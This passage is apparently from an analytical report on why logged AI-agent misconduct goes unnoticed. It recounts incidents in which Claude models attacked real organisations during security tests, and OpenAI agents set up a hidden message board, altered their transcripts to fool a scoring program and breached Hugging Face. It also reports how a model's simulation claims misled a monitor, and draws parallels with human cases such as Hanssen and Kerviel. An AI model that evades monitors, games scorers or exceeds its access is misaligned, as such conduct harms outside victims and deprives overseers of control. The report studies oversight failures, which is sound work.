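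Suppose 5 of the 50 transcripts that staff read each week are planted. The company would have 260 test results after a year. If reviewers missed 30% of planted cases, the company's estimate of that rate would usually be within about six percentage points of the true figure. After one month, with 20 results, the estimate could easily be off by 20 points. The test would take up a tenth of the audit budget.

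Planted cases can also make people better at the search, because targets no longer seem so rare. The evidence for this is fairly good. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only one helped. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which half of the images contained a target and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

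In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the planted targets through the search instead, and this worked about as well. Students who looked for a T among Ls found more of the real targets, with almost no extra false alarms. When students looked for both T and O but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. A version with eye tracking helped explain why. People looked first at letters that resembled the one planted most often, and detection rose from 68% to 76% even though they didn't inspect more of the letters on the screen.

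If this holds for transcripts, reviewers who practise on crude planted attacks will find more crude attacks but won't find more of the subtle ones. The company would also have to choose between measuring how reviewers normally perform, which takes only a few planted cases, and improving their performance. If it planted enough cases to change how reviewers search, the measured miss rate would be lower than normal, and would apply only while the company kept planting cases at that rate.

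Chen and Howe compared planted cases with the system in Australian breast screening, where two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. They had one person read each image and used the time saved to add so many planted targets that 44% of the images contained one. In a task with simulated tumours, people found more targets this way but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe saw no convincing gain in people's ability to tell images with a target from those without, and advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

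Changing the question reviewers answer might also help. Becker and colleagues describe a study in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people had to point to the item most like the target instead of answering yes or no. The effect came back in a later study when people also had to decide whether their pick was a real target. An AI company could ask each reviewer to name the most worrying action in every transcript. This would at least force a full reading, but someone would still have to decide which of those actions to pursue.

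### Second readers and specialists

If two people each recognise 70% of harmful transcripts and their mistakes are unrelated, between them they will recognise 91%. But in one of Wolfe's experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Later work on simulated mammograms found that double reading substantially reduced misses, so it is still unclear how much a second reviewer helps.

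Even if two readers make unrelated mistakes, having both read each transcript halves the number of transcripts a fixed budget can cover. With 50 readings a week, staff could read 50 transcripts once or 25 twice. If all the transcripts were equally likely to be harmful, single reading would catch about 54% more harmful cases. Double reading would catch more only if the top 25 transcripts contained more than about 3.3 times as many harmful ones as the next 25.

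In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, although a person and a program might be expected to make different mistakes. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, stressed that the classifier alone still lets 11% through. Attentive reviewers might catch more of those than the hurried testers did.

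Specialists should recognise faults that a general reader can't, as the biologists did. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance what expertise a review requires, and give reviewers enough time and the authority to halt an agent. Specialists are scarce, so it helps to send them only the cases that need them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' records and stated how confident they were. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%, probably because the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance. This sorting works for honest errors, but an agent that was hiding something would have good reason to report that it was confident.

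## AI incidents that sat unread in the logs

In January 2026, during a security test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into computer systems unrelated to the test. Anthropic had a transcript of the run but didn't discover the break-in until August. Other agents at Anthropic and OpenAI also left clear evidence of serious misconduct that year, and it took weeks or months for anyone to understand it. The delays had little to do with how well the agents hid their actions. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal what they had done. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their transcripts, but they also discussed their plans in tens of thousands of messages on the company's own systems.

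### Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic has found four incidents of this kind, all in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access, and it attacked real organisations. The transcripts contained the attacks and Claude's reasoning about them, but nobody monitored them in real time, and Anthropic's automated reviews of a sample of transcripts did not reveal the attacks.

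Anthropic found three of the four incidents because of another company's disclosure, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began to review its own tests on 23 July, saw signs of internet access the same day, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence of it had gone unread for about three months.

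The three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500, so someone who picked 50 runs at random would have had a 0.2% chance of opening one of the six.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude attacked, and they had not noticed anything either. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The removal came far sooner than any review of the logs, yet Anthropic learned of the package only when it searched its own transcripts in July.

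Rep. Casar's office saw nothing in Anthropic's answers suggesting that the company's systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own. Anthropic began its review because a competitor had just admitted to a similar failure. The company calls the review proactive, and it did find the attacks before the victims did.

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents for the July search, and the agents missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. When they scanned it, they found the January incident, which was by then about seven months old.

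Anthropic then widened its search with the two-stage rescan of 481 million transcripts described earlier, which included training runs, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to security. It found nothing else as serious. But the first stage kept only transcripts with signs of internet access, so the rescan could have missed an agent that quietly weakened a safety test on Anthropic's own computers.

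Anthropic found less serious cases when it reviewed its evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes several that the company disclosed later. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, found a police appeal about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. The tip was dated 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its review. The police department's system had marked it as spam, and the department confirmed the submission after Anthropic told it about the incident. Claude Mythos 5 requested an access token from a state agency's website to collect data without paying the fee.

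### Reading the same transcripts twice

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed after the transcripts were found. On 30 July, it judged that they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. By 31 August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

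Further experiments supported the second reading. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When the new evidence made a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that the model wrote several times in the original transcript that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. A reviewer who read the whole transcript in spring or summer could still have classified the incident as an honest mistake.

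Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which can interview employees and see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers how AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

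### Testing monitors on the known attacks

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One was its offline monitor, which is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. Another was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

| Incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
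| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled it. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

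Withholding the reasoning from the monitor might fix this, but it would also have made the monitor miss the internal research model. In that run, the monitor flagged only the reasoning, in which the model recognised that its target was real, and nothing in the instructions, tool calls or results. A company could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and accept more false alarms.

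Catching the internal research model also took some luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped its attack, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the monitor might have had nothing to flag in a second run of the same test.

The auto-mode classifier did well on Mythos 5, where the offline monitor failed, but did badly on the internal research model, which the offline monitor caught. A flag from either would have been enough in all three cases. But Anthropic doesn't use auto mode in security tests, because it flags too much of the work those tests require.

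Two other results are weaker than they look. The classifiers that stop the public from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens. But by then the classifiers had processed only the instructions, which described an attack exercise, so they would presumably have blocked harmless runs of the same tests too. Anthropic's new blocking monitors for test environments also caught these behaviours reliably, but the company built them after the incidents, when it had a good idea of what they needed to detect.

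All of these results assume that the monitor reads the actions, but the incidents fell in the category of traffic that Anthropic's fuller monitor samples at only 0.2%. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 actions and the monitor has an independent 0.2% chance of reading each one. If it flags half of the actions it reads, it has about a 63% chance of raising at least one flag. If it flags 1%, as in the Mythos 5 case, the chance is about 2%. These figures are rough because a sampled request often includes earlier steps. Even if the monitor had raised a flag, only 50 of that week's roughly 100,000 flags were read.

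### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI staff saw several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face but didn't understand them. The company's agents had access to a shared store of software packages, and some found that they could leave notes for one another there. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first note, asking others for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, which created a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a company team noticed an agent using the board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access.

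On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the package store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that the package store failed late on 4 July. The next day, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages and set up a new board. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face.

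OpenAI's problem was different from Anthropic's. People at OpenAI had come across the agents' misconduct three times before the attack, but what they learned didn't reach everyone who needed it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered, although responders had identified a board eight days earlier. Staff seem to have treated the July break-in as a fault in one piece of software. They fixed it but left the agents with the same reasons to look for another way through.

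OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept similar tests closed while they found out why the agents were cooperating, they would have had two weeks before the attack began.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI found that its package store had been compromised and linked this to its cybersecurity tests. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised, nine days after the attack began, that both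 companies were investigating the same incident.

Reading a small sample of transcripts might have exposed this plot much sooner. OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the new board. If the total was between 20,000 and 90,000, that was 1.3% to 6% of the agents. Someone who read 50 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 50% to 95% chance of opening at least one that involved the board. To prevent the attack, the reader would have had to open it within about three days and get to the right part of a very long transcript. Recognising the problem should have been fairly easy, since a common reaction among agents that found the board was "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

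OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which might have caught such a line, did not run on these tests. The company says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI later let outside investigators examine the record. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and reported on them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied the board and about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. In that period the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

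Many of the agents had received a task that a mistake had made impossible, and they wanted to trick the program that scored their work. Few seem to have set out to attack Hugging Face. They used the board to divide up the research. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

The investigators had the whole board, but it was too large for them to simply read through. At ten seconds for each message or file, one person would need more than 190 hours to read all 70,000, and the transcripts were far longer. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went to experiments.

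They also misread a key word at first. "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and they took it to mean the first phase of a project. They didn't learn until their third visit, more than two weeks after the first, that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They were specialists who already knew that there had been an attack, roughly when it happened and which agents to study. A reviewer who came across a few of the messages in June would have known much less.

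During their second and third visits, they also needed OpenAI to explain how it had put together the first sets of transcripts, and then to supply a more complete set. The transcripts they received were still missing a small share of the agents' communication.

### Missing and false records

The agents had also altered some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating, and they looked for ways to edit or delete the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found some false commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, which would be around 90 of the 1,300. All the alterations they saw were small, so the transcripts still showed most of what happened.

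An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and the employee's agents deleted computing jobs. The agents weren't logged, so Anthropic had no transcript to search. If the agents had copied a file instead, nothing would have gone missing, and no later search of Anthropic's transcripts could have found the copying.

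Anthropic left contractor conversations unfiltered until April 2026, but this was a less serious loss because the company still had the text. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 contractors had unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many with checks too weak to stop even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about.

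After Anthropic scanned the stored text, staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that hadn't come from deliberate testing, and 30 random ones from the tests. They found no concerning misuse in the 62, but they read them months after many of the conversations took place. If a contractor had obtained dangerous information in May 2025, Anthropic would have learned of it about a year later, too late to intervene.

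### Searching with and without a tip

The delays varied a great deal, as did the events that ended them.

| What happened | Start | When people noticed | Delay | What drew attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems | January | August | About 7 months | Staff gathering transcripts for METR |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months | OpenAI's disclosure |
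| OpenAI's agents began leaving notes | 12 May | Late May | About 2 weeks | An internal team's observation |
| OpenAI's agents took control of the package store | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | 1 to 9 days | A security tool, then an outage |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days | Contact with the victim |

Routine monitoring partly worked. In the September incident described earlier, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes. OpenAI's security tool raised its June alert within a day of the takeover, but it monitored network traffic, not transcripts. The discoveries that depended on searching stored transcripts came after someone outside the company had given it a reason to look.

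The Mythos 5 incident gives the clearest comparison between targeted searches and general monitoring. Anthropic's July search and its later rescan both found the incident, but the general offline monitor would probably have missed it. The searches looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet during a test that was supposed to have no connection, which could be checked regardless of how the model justified its actions. The monitor had to judge whether each action was harmful, and the model's reasoning misled it. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic already knew about the incident when it ran the rescan and could make sure that its method found it.

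Many more false alarms are also acceptable in a one-off search than in continuous monitoring. The first stage of the rescan flagged 1.9% of the transcripts for further review. If Anthropic applied the same test to the 50 to 100 million transcripts its agents may produce each week, it would flag about one to two million, or 10 to 19 times as many as its monitors flag now. AI models could review them all, as they did in the rescan, but the company would have to pay for that every week and for every kind of misconduct it wanted to look for.

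With a well-chosen question, people can therefore get strong evidence from an unread log within a day, but somebody has to think of the question first. In these cases it passed from one organisation to the next. Hugging Face noticed an attack, OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. METR (2026) has since scanned its own evaluations, and its initial search found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them. If Hugging Face had been as unobservant as the two organisations that Anthropic reached, OpenAI might have taken longer to understand what its agents had done, and Anthropic might not have searched when it did.

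The known incidents are also a biased sample, because an attack on another company creates a victim who may notice and complain. An agent that subtly distorted its developer's safety research would have no outside victim, so a tip would be less likely. Most of the agents in these cases were pursuing the task they had been given, often openly, yet their transcripts sat unread for up to seven months. A more careful agent's transcripts might go unread for at least as long.

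Companies also have a legal reason to delay reviewing their logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report serious incidents, such as those in the EU's AI Act, begin only when a company knows about the incident. A company that left its transcripts unread would therefore avoid having to report incidents that a search would have found. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and that rule would have the same gap if the duty began only once the company knew. Also requiring a minimum amount of scanning, or a new search when a competitor discloses a new kind of incident, would remove some of the advantage of not looking.

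## Human plots that left records nobody checked

Human organisations have also kept records that could have exposed a spy or a fraudster, and failed to use them. When such a case comes out, an official inquiry often reconstructs what was on file and who had looked at it. The chain from record to response broke at a different stage in each of these five cases:

| Case | What was on record | How much people had examined | How long it lasted | What ended it |
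|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow | Thousands of improper searches of FBI case files | Apparently none | 1979 to 2001, with gaps | Information that identified him in late 2000 |
| The FBI's foreign-language recordings | 4.8 million hours of audio from 2006 to 2008 | 75% | Backlogs from 2001 or earlier until at least 2008 | No single event |
| Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale | More than 1,000 false entries and 74 alerts | All the alerts, but only one exposed him | 2005 to January 2008 | A calculation of the capital the bank needed |
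| Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager | Six substantial complaints and years of client statements | Five official reviews, with no outside check of his trades | At least 16 years | His confession |
| Turkey's failed coup of 2016 and the ByLock messaging app | About 17 million messages | Unknown for the period before the coup | App in use from 2014 to early 2016 | An officer's tip, then resistance to the coup |

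Only the FBI recordings have a review rate in the usual sense, because figures exist for both the amount collected and the amount nobody had listened to.

### Searches that nobody audited

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Soviet and later Russian intelligence in three periods. In the last one, from 1999 to 2001, he took most of his material from the Automated Case Support system, a database of FBI investigations. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) that he had run thousands of searches for sensitive information he had no need to know. The database kept an audit trail, but the FBI didn't review audit trails unless someone had alleged wrongdoing.

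Some of Hanssen's searches would have been very hard to explain. He looked up his own name in several spellings, his home address, the code names of espionage investigations and the places where he left packages for the Russians. Because he didn't hack into any files, software that looked only for break-ins would have missed him. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs reported in *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) that he used only his ordinary access rights, and that about 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions.

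Nobody has published the total number of searches that FBI employees made, so the review rate for the whole database can't be calculated. Even a small random audit might have picked one of Hanssen's improper searches. Suppose he made 2,000 of them, a cautious reading of "thousands", and an auditor checked one search in every 1,000. The auditor would have had about an 86% chance of picking at least one of his. But most of them might have passed for ordinary work by a counterintelligence agent. If only 20 were plainly incriminating, the auditor would have had a 2% chance of picking at least one of those, or 18% if the auditor checked one search in every 100.

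A targeted search of the FBI's records would have worked better than a random sample. The FBI could have looked for employees who had searched for their own names, or who had opened files from a secret hunt for a Russian spy without working on it. Hanssen had done both. Other employees may have looked themselves up out of curiosity, so the results would have included innocent people, but probably few enough to interview.

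Hanssen told the commission that he probably wouldn't have made such queries if the FBI had been monitoring computer use, and he told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. He had an interest in blaming the FBI's security, so these statements are only weak evidence that audits would have deterred him. No audit of the database could have prevented the worst of the damage, because it was done before the database existed. The inspector general found that his spying between 1985 and 1991 contributed to the execution of at least three people who had worked for the United States.

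The FBI also missed warnings outside its logs. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor dismissed his concerns. Later, FBI computer specialists found password-breaking software on Hanssen's computer, but a security manager accepted his explanation that he had needed it to connect a colour printer.

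Meanwhile the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It opened a case on Hanssen only in late 2000, after receiving information that identified him, and arrested him in February 2001. FBI staff then went through the audit logs and found that he had opened thousands of files. Reviewing the same logs years earlier could have raised suspicions about him.

More than two years after the arrest, the FBI's audits still relied on agents to check who had looked at their cases, and agents got no immediate notice of unauthorised attempts. In 2007 government auditors found that security had improved but that some fixes were incomplete, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

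### Recordings that nobody heard

The FBI also records foreign-language conversations in terrorism and espionage cases. A linguist has to listen to a recording before anyone knows what is in it, and for years the FBI collected more recordings than its linguists could review. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General noted in a July 2004 audit that earlier reviews had found severe shortages of linguists and thousands of hours of unreviewed tapes.

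The backlog had grown since then. By April 2004 the FBI had not reviewed more than 123,000 hours of audio in languages associated with terrorism and more than 370,000 hours in languages associated with counterintelligence, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Audit finds FBI backlog of untranslated intercepts*. The first figure covers the period since 11 September 2001, and the second presumably does too.

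The inspector general's later audit, *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up*, reports that the FBI collected about 827,000 hours of audio in the 2003 fiscal year. At that pace, the FBI would have collected about 2.1 million hours between September 2001 and April 2004, and the unheard backlog would have been about 23% of the total. This estimate is rough because the pace probably differed in other years.

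More money didn't solve the problem. Between the 2001 and 2004 fiscal years, the FBI's budget for language services more than tripled, from $21.5 million to about $70 million, but the number of linguists rose by only 37%, from 883 to 1,214. According to a summary of a later audit by Privacy SOS, an advocacy site, the FBI had fewer linguists from 2006 to 2008 than in 2005 and hadn't listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of audio it had collected. It had reviewed all 4.8 million pages of text, but not 14.2 million of its 46 million electronic files. Listening to the remaining audio would have taken 667 people a full year, at 1,800 working hours each.

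The raw figures may make the backlog look more dangerous than it was. In its *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005), the FBI cited the inspector general's finding that none of the counterterrorism audio backlog in March 2005 came from the highest-priority cases. Of the 1.2 million hours of unheard audio in the later audit, only 47,000 concerned counterterrorism and 1.1 million concerned counterintelligence.

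The FBI had to decide which cases were most urgent before anyone had heard the recordings. Putting urgent cases first makes sense when linguists are scarce, but the bureau's long pursuit of the wrong man in the Hanssen case is a warning that such rankings can be wrong. The inspector general's follow-up also found that the bureau had kept no statistics on unreviewed material by language or type of case, so auditors couldn't tell precisely how much of it concerned terrorism.

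These audits measured a backlog and not a missed plot, so the harm it did is unknown.

### Alerts that staff closed

Jérôme Kerviel's job at Société Générale was to trade around a product the bank sold to investors, while keeping the bank's own risk small. From 2005 he also bet the bank's money on whether shares, and later whole stock indexes, would rise or fall. To hide a bet, he entered an invented trade in the opposite direction, so the two appeared to cancel out, and deleted it before anyone had to confirm it. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, counts 947 invented trades of this kind, another 115 sets of invented trades that hid his profits and losses, and at least nine false accounting adjustments.

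Eleven kinds of check raised 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors linked 39 of them directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, an article in the trade press, gives the total as 93, so the number depends on what counts as an alert. The inspectors counted e-mail exchanges in which control staff had raised an anomaly, which means someone had looked at every alert they counted.

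On these figures, 86% of the alerts were connected with the fraud, far more than the small share of money-laundering alerts that prove useful. But the inspectors were searching for alerts about one man they already knew was guilty. They gave no total for other traders, and staff may have seen many similar anomalies with innocent causes. The share of all the bank's alerts that pointed to real fraud is therefore unknown.

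Staff usually followed their procedures, but the procedures didn't require them to check whether Kerviel's explanations were true. Teams that reconciled two sets of figures were satisfied once he had corrected the discrepancy. The market-risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, attributed them to recurring problems with recording trades and notified Kerviel and his managers. He forged seven e-mails to support his answers. He also invented many types of trade, which meant he less often had to explain himself to the same people twice. One of the alerts began when Kerviel asked why his brokerage fees were so high.

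Kerviel's managers didn't follow up either. His desk had no manager for two and a half months in early 2007, and in March Kerviel himself approved the results of his main trading account. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and trusted his traders to answer questions. He didn't react in November 2007 when the Eurex exchange wrote to the bank about Kerviel's activity and mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours.

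The inspectors also found signs that a trading assistant, one of the people responsible for checking Kerviel, had helped him. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the invented trades, but the inspectors left it to the courts to decide whether he had colluded. They concluded that Kerviel's managers did not know his methods or the size of his bets, though his former manager had tolerated smaller unauthorised bets. Kerviel has maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing, and the bank had an obvious interest in finding that they did not.

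A routine check finally exposed Kerviel in January 2008, when staff who calculated how much capital the bank needed noticed that eight of his trades with a single counterparty produced a risk figure of €3 billion. They e-mailed and met with him, and by 20 January the bank had discovered his real position.

Of the 39 alerts directly linked to Jérôme Kerviel's fraud at Société Générale, 36 came before 2008. At the end of 2007, his hidden trades had made about €1.5 billion in profit. He then bet €49 billion on rising stock indexes between 2 and 18 January 2008, and the bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed that position. Anyone who had understood one of the earlier alerts could have prevented the January bet. The bank could also have added a simple check on deleted trades, because nobody was monitoring those trades at the time.

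### Trades that nobody verified outside the firm

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money with money that other clients had put in. He told clients that he earned steady returns by trading shares and options. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had "more than ample information" from detailed complaints to justify a thorough investigation, according to its inspector general (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Inspector General Report*, 2009).

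The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* lists six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. SEC staff carried out three examinations and two investigations in that time, but they relied too much on what Madoff told them and didn't check his trades with independent third parties. The report found no evidence that any improper connection with Madoff or his family had influenced their work.

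SEC investigators could fairly easily have checked whether Madoff held the shares he claimed. In 2006 he gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of who holds US shares. He later said he had expected them to find out within days that the shares weren't there, but they never used the number to verify his holdings.

The total number of documents in the Madoff case hasn't been published, so the review rate can't be calculated, but a high one wouldn't have helped much. Madoff produced the statements himself, and an examiner could have read every page without learning whether the trades had taken place. Kerviel's colleagues made a similar mistake by relying on him to explain his own anomalies, as did the monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. Madoff's scheme ended in December 2008, when clients asked to withdraw more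 money than he had. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities.

### What Turkey knew before the coup

On 15 July 2016 part of Turkey's military tried to seize power and failed. The government blames followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement. Many of them had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that operated from 2014 until early 2016. Turkey's intelligence agency, MİT, obtained data from the app's server and later reported about 215,000 accounts and 17 million messages.

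It is unclear how many of the messages MİT had decrypted and read before the coup on 15 July 2016, so no review rate can be calculated. In August 2016 a Turkish official told Reuters that the agency had been working on the data since May 2015 and had identified nearly 40,000 suspected members of Gülen's network, including 600 ranking military personnel, by mapping the connections between users. The official also said that the plotters had not planned the coup on ByLock, because users had abandoned the app once they realised it was no longer secure. Prosecutors received the data in December 2016, and much of the work on individual users' messages came after that.

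If the official's account is right, MİT knew many suspects' names but had no record of the plan. Even reading all 17 million messages might not have revealed the date of the coup.

The list of users was also a poor guide to who would take part. The Turkish military put the number of soldiers involved at about 8,650. Even if all of them had held ByLock accounts, they would have made up only 4% of the listed users. The government reportedly intended to remove suspected Gülenist officers at a meeting in August, which may have prompted the plotters to act when they did. MİT got its clearest warning from an army officer who came to the agency on the afternoon of 15 July. The plotters then moved hours earlier than planned, which contributed to their failure.

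The official's account is hard to verify, and the government had reason to show it had been watching the movement closely. The ByLock data is also disputed. In December 2017 prosecutors announced that investigators had wrongly linked 11,480 people to ByLock because other apps had redirected their phones to its servers. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkish courts had treated use of the app almost automatically as proof of membership in an armed terrorist organisation. It also found that the defendant had no real chance to challenge the data.

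### How often a warning leads to action

Individual cases can't show how often people act on warnings in general. US reports of suspicious financial activity provide broader data, because banks and other firms must send them to one part of the Treasury. By the official count, they filed 4.7 million reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or nearly 13,000 a day. The government doesn't regularly publish how many led to an investigation.

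The best-known estimate of the follow-up rate comes from the Bank Policy Institute survey described earlier, in which banks that kept track said investigators had followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. If that rate held for all 4.7 million reports, investigators would follow up on about 188,000 a year. But the survey covers a small group of banks in 2017, and a median across banks can differ from the share of all reports. Banks also know about a follow-up only if investigators contact them. Investigators can search the Treasury's database without doing so, which would make the true rate higher.

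The 87% figure for tax prosecutions, mentioned earlier, could be correct even if very few reports are followed up, because it is the share of cases that had a related report, not the share of reports that led to a case. If investigators recommended 2,000 cases a year (an invented number), 1,740 would have a related report. At one report per case, that would be about 0.04% of a year's reports. The full share would be higher because other agencies use the reports too.

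A report about someone nobody suspects has to attract attention on its own, and most such reports probably don't. The alerts about Kerviel and the records of Hanssen's searches drew little attention until someone had another reason to investigate.

### Plots that never reach an inquiry

All five cases became known because something eventually brought them to light, and inquiries usually follow only when the damage is large. This leaves out two groups of plots. Some are never discovered, and others end so early, because of a routine check, that nobody writes a report about them. The invented figures in this table show how much this can hide:

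| What happens to 100 plots | If routine checks work well | If routine checks work badly |
|---|---|---|
| A routine check stops them early | 70 | 5 |
| They run for years and lead to an inquiry | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody ever discovers them | 20 | 85 |

Suppose ten plots out of 100 lead to inquiries. Those inquiries might all describe neglected records and ignored warnings. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that routine checks almost never work, even if checks had stopped 70 of the 100 plots. They also couldn't tell whether 20 plots or 85 had gone undiscovered.

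Federal authorities did not know that Hanssen had spied between 1979 and 1981 until he told them after his arrest. If he had stopped for good in 1981, when his wife caught him with a message from his handlers, they would probably still not know. His case is a reason to doubt the usual counts of spies. The commission reports that 80 employees of the US government and its contractors were convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999, and that reported cases doubled between the 1950s and the 1970s and again in the 1980s, but it notes that such data leaves out undetected espionage. The increase could mean that there were more spies, that investigators got better at catching them, or both.

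Frauds that supervisors stop early leave few public records. In July 2005 Kerviel's manager noticed an unauthorised bet of about €10 million on shares in the insurer Allianz and reprimanded him informally. If Kerviel had stopped there, ordinary supervision would have ended the fraud. The incident appears in a public report only because he went on to lose billions.

A search for similar cases can partly correct for this bias. After discovering the fraud, Société Générale's inspectors examined 315 other people involved in trading whose transactions or circumstances resembled Kerviel's. They found nobody who had used his methods, which suggests that his kind of fraud was rare at the bank. But they looked only for the techniques and warning signs they knew from his case, so they could have missed a trader who hid losses differently. Random tax audits avoid that problem because they also select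 people whom nobody suspects.

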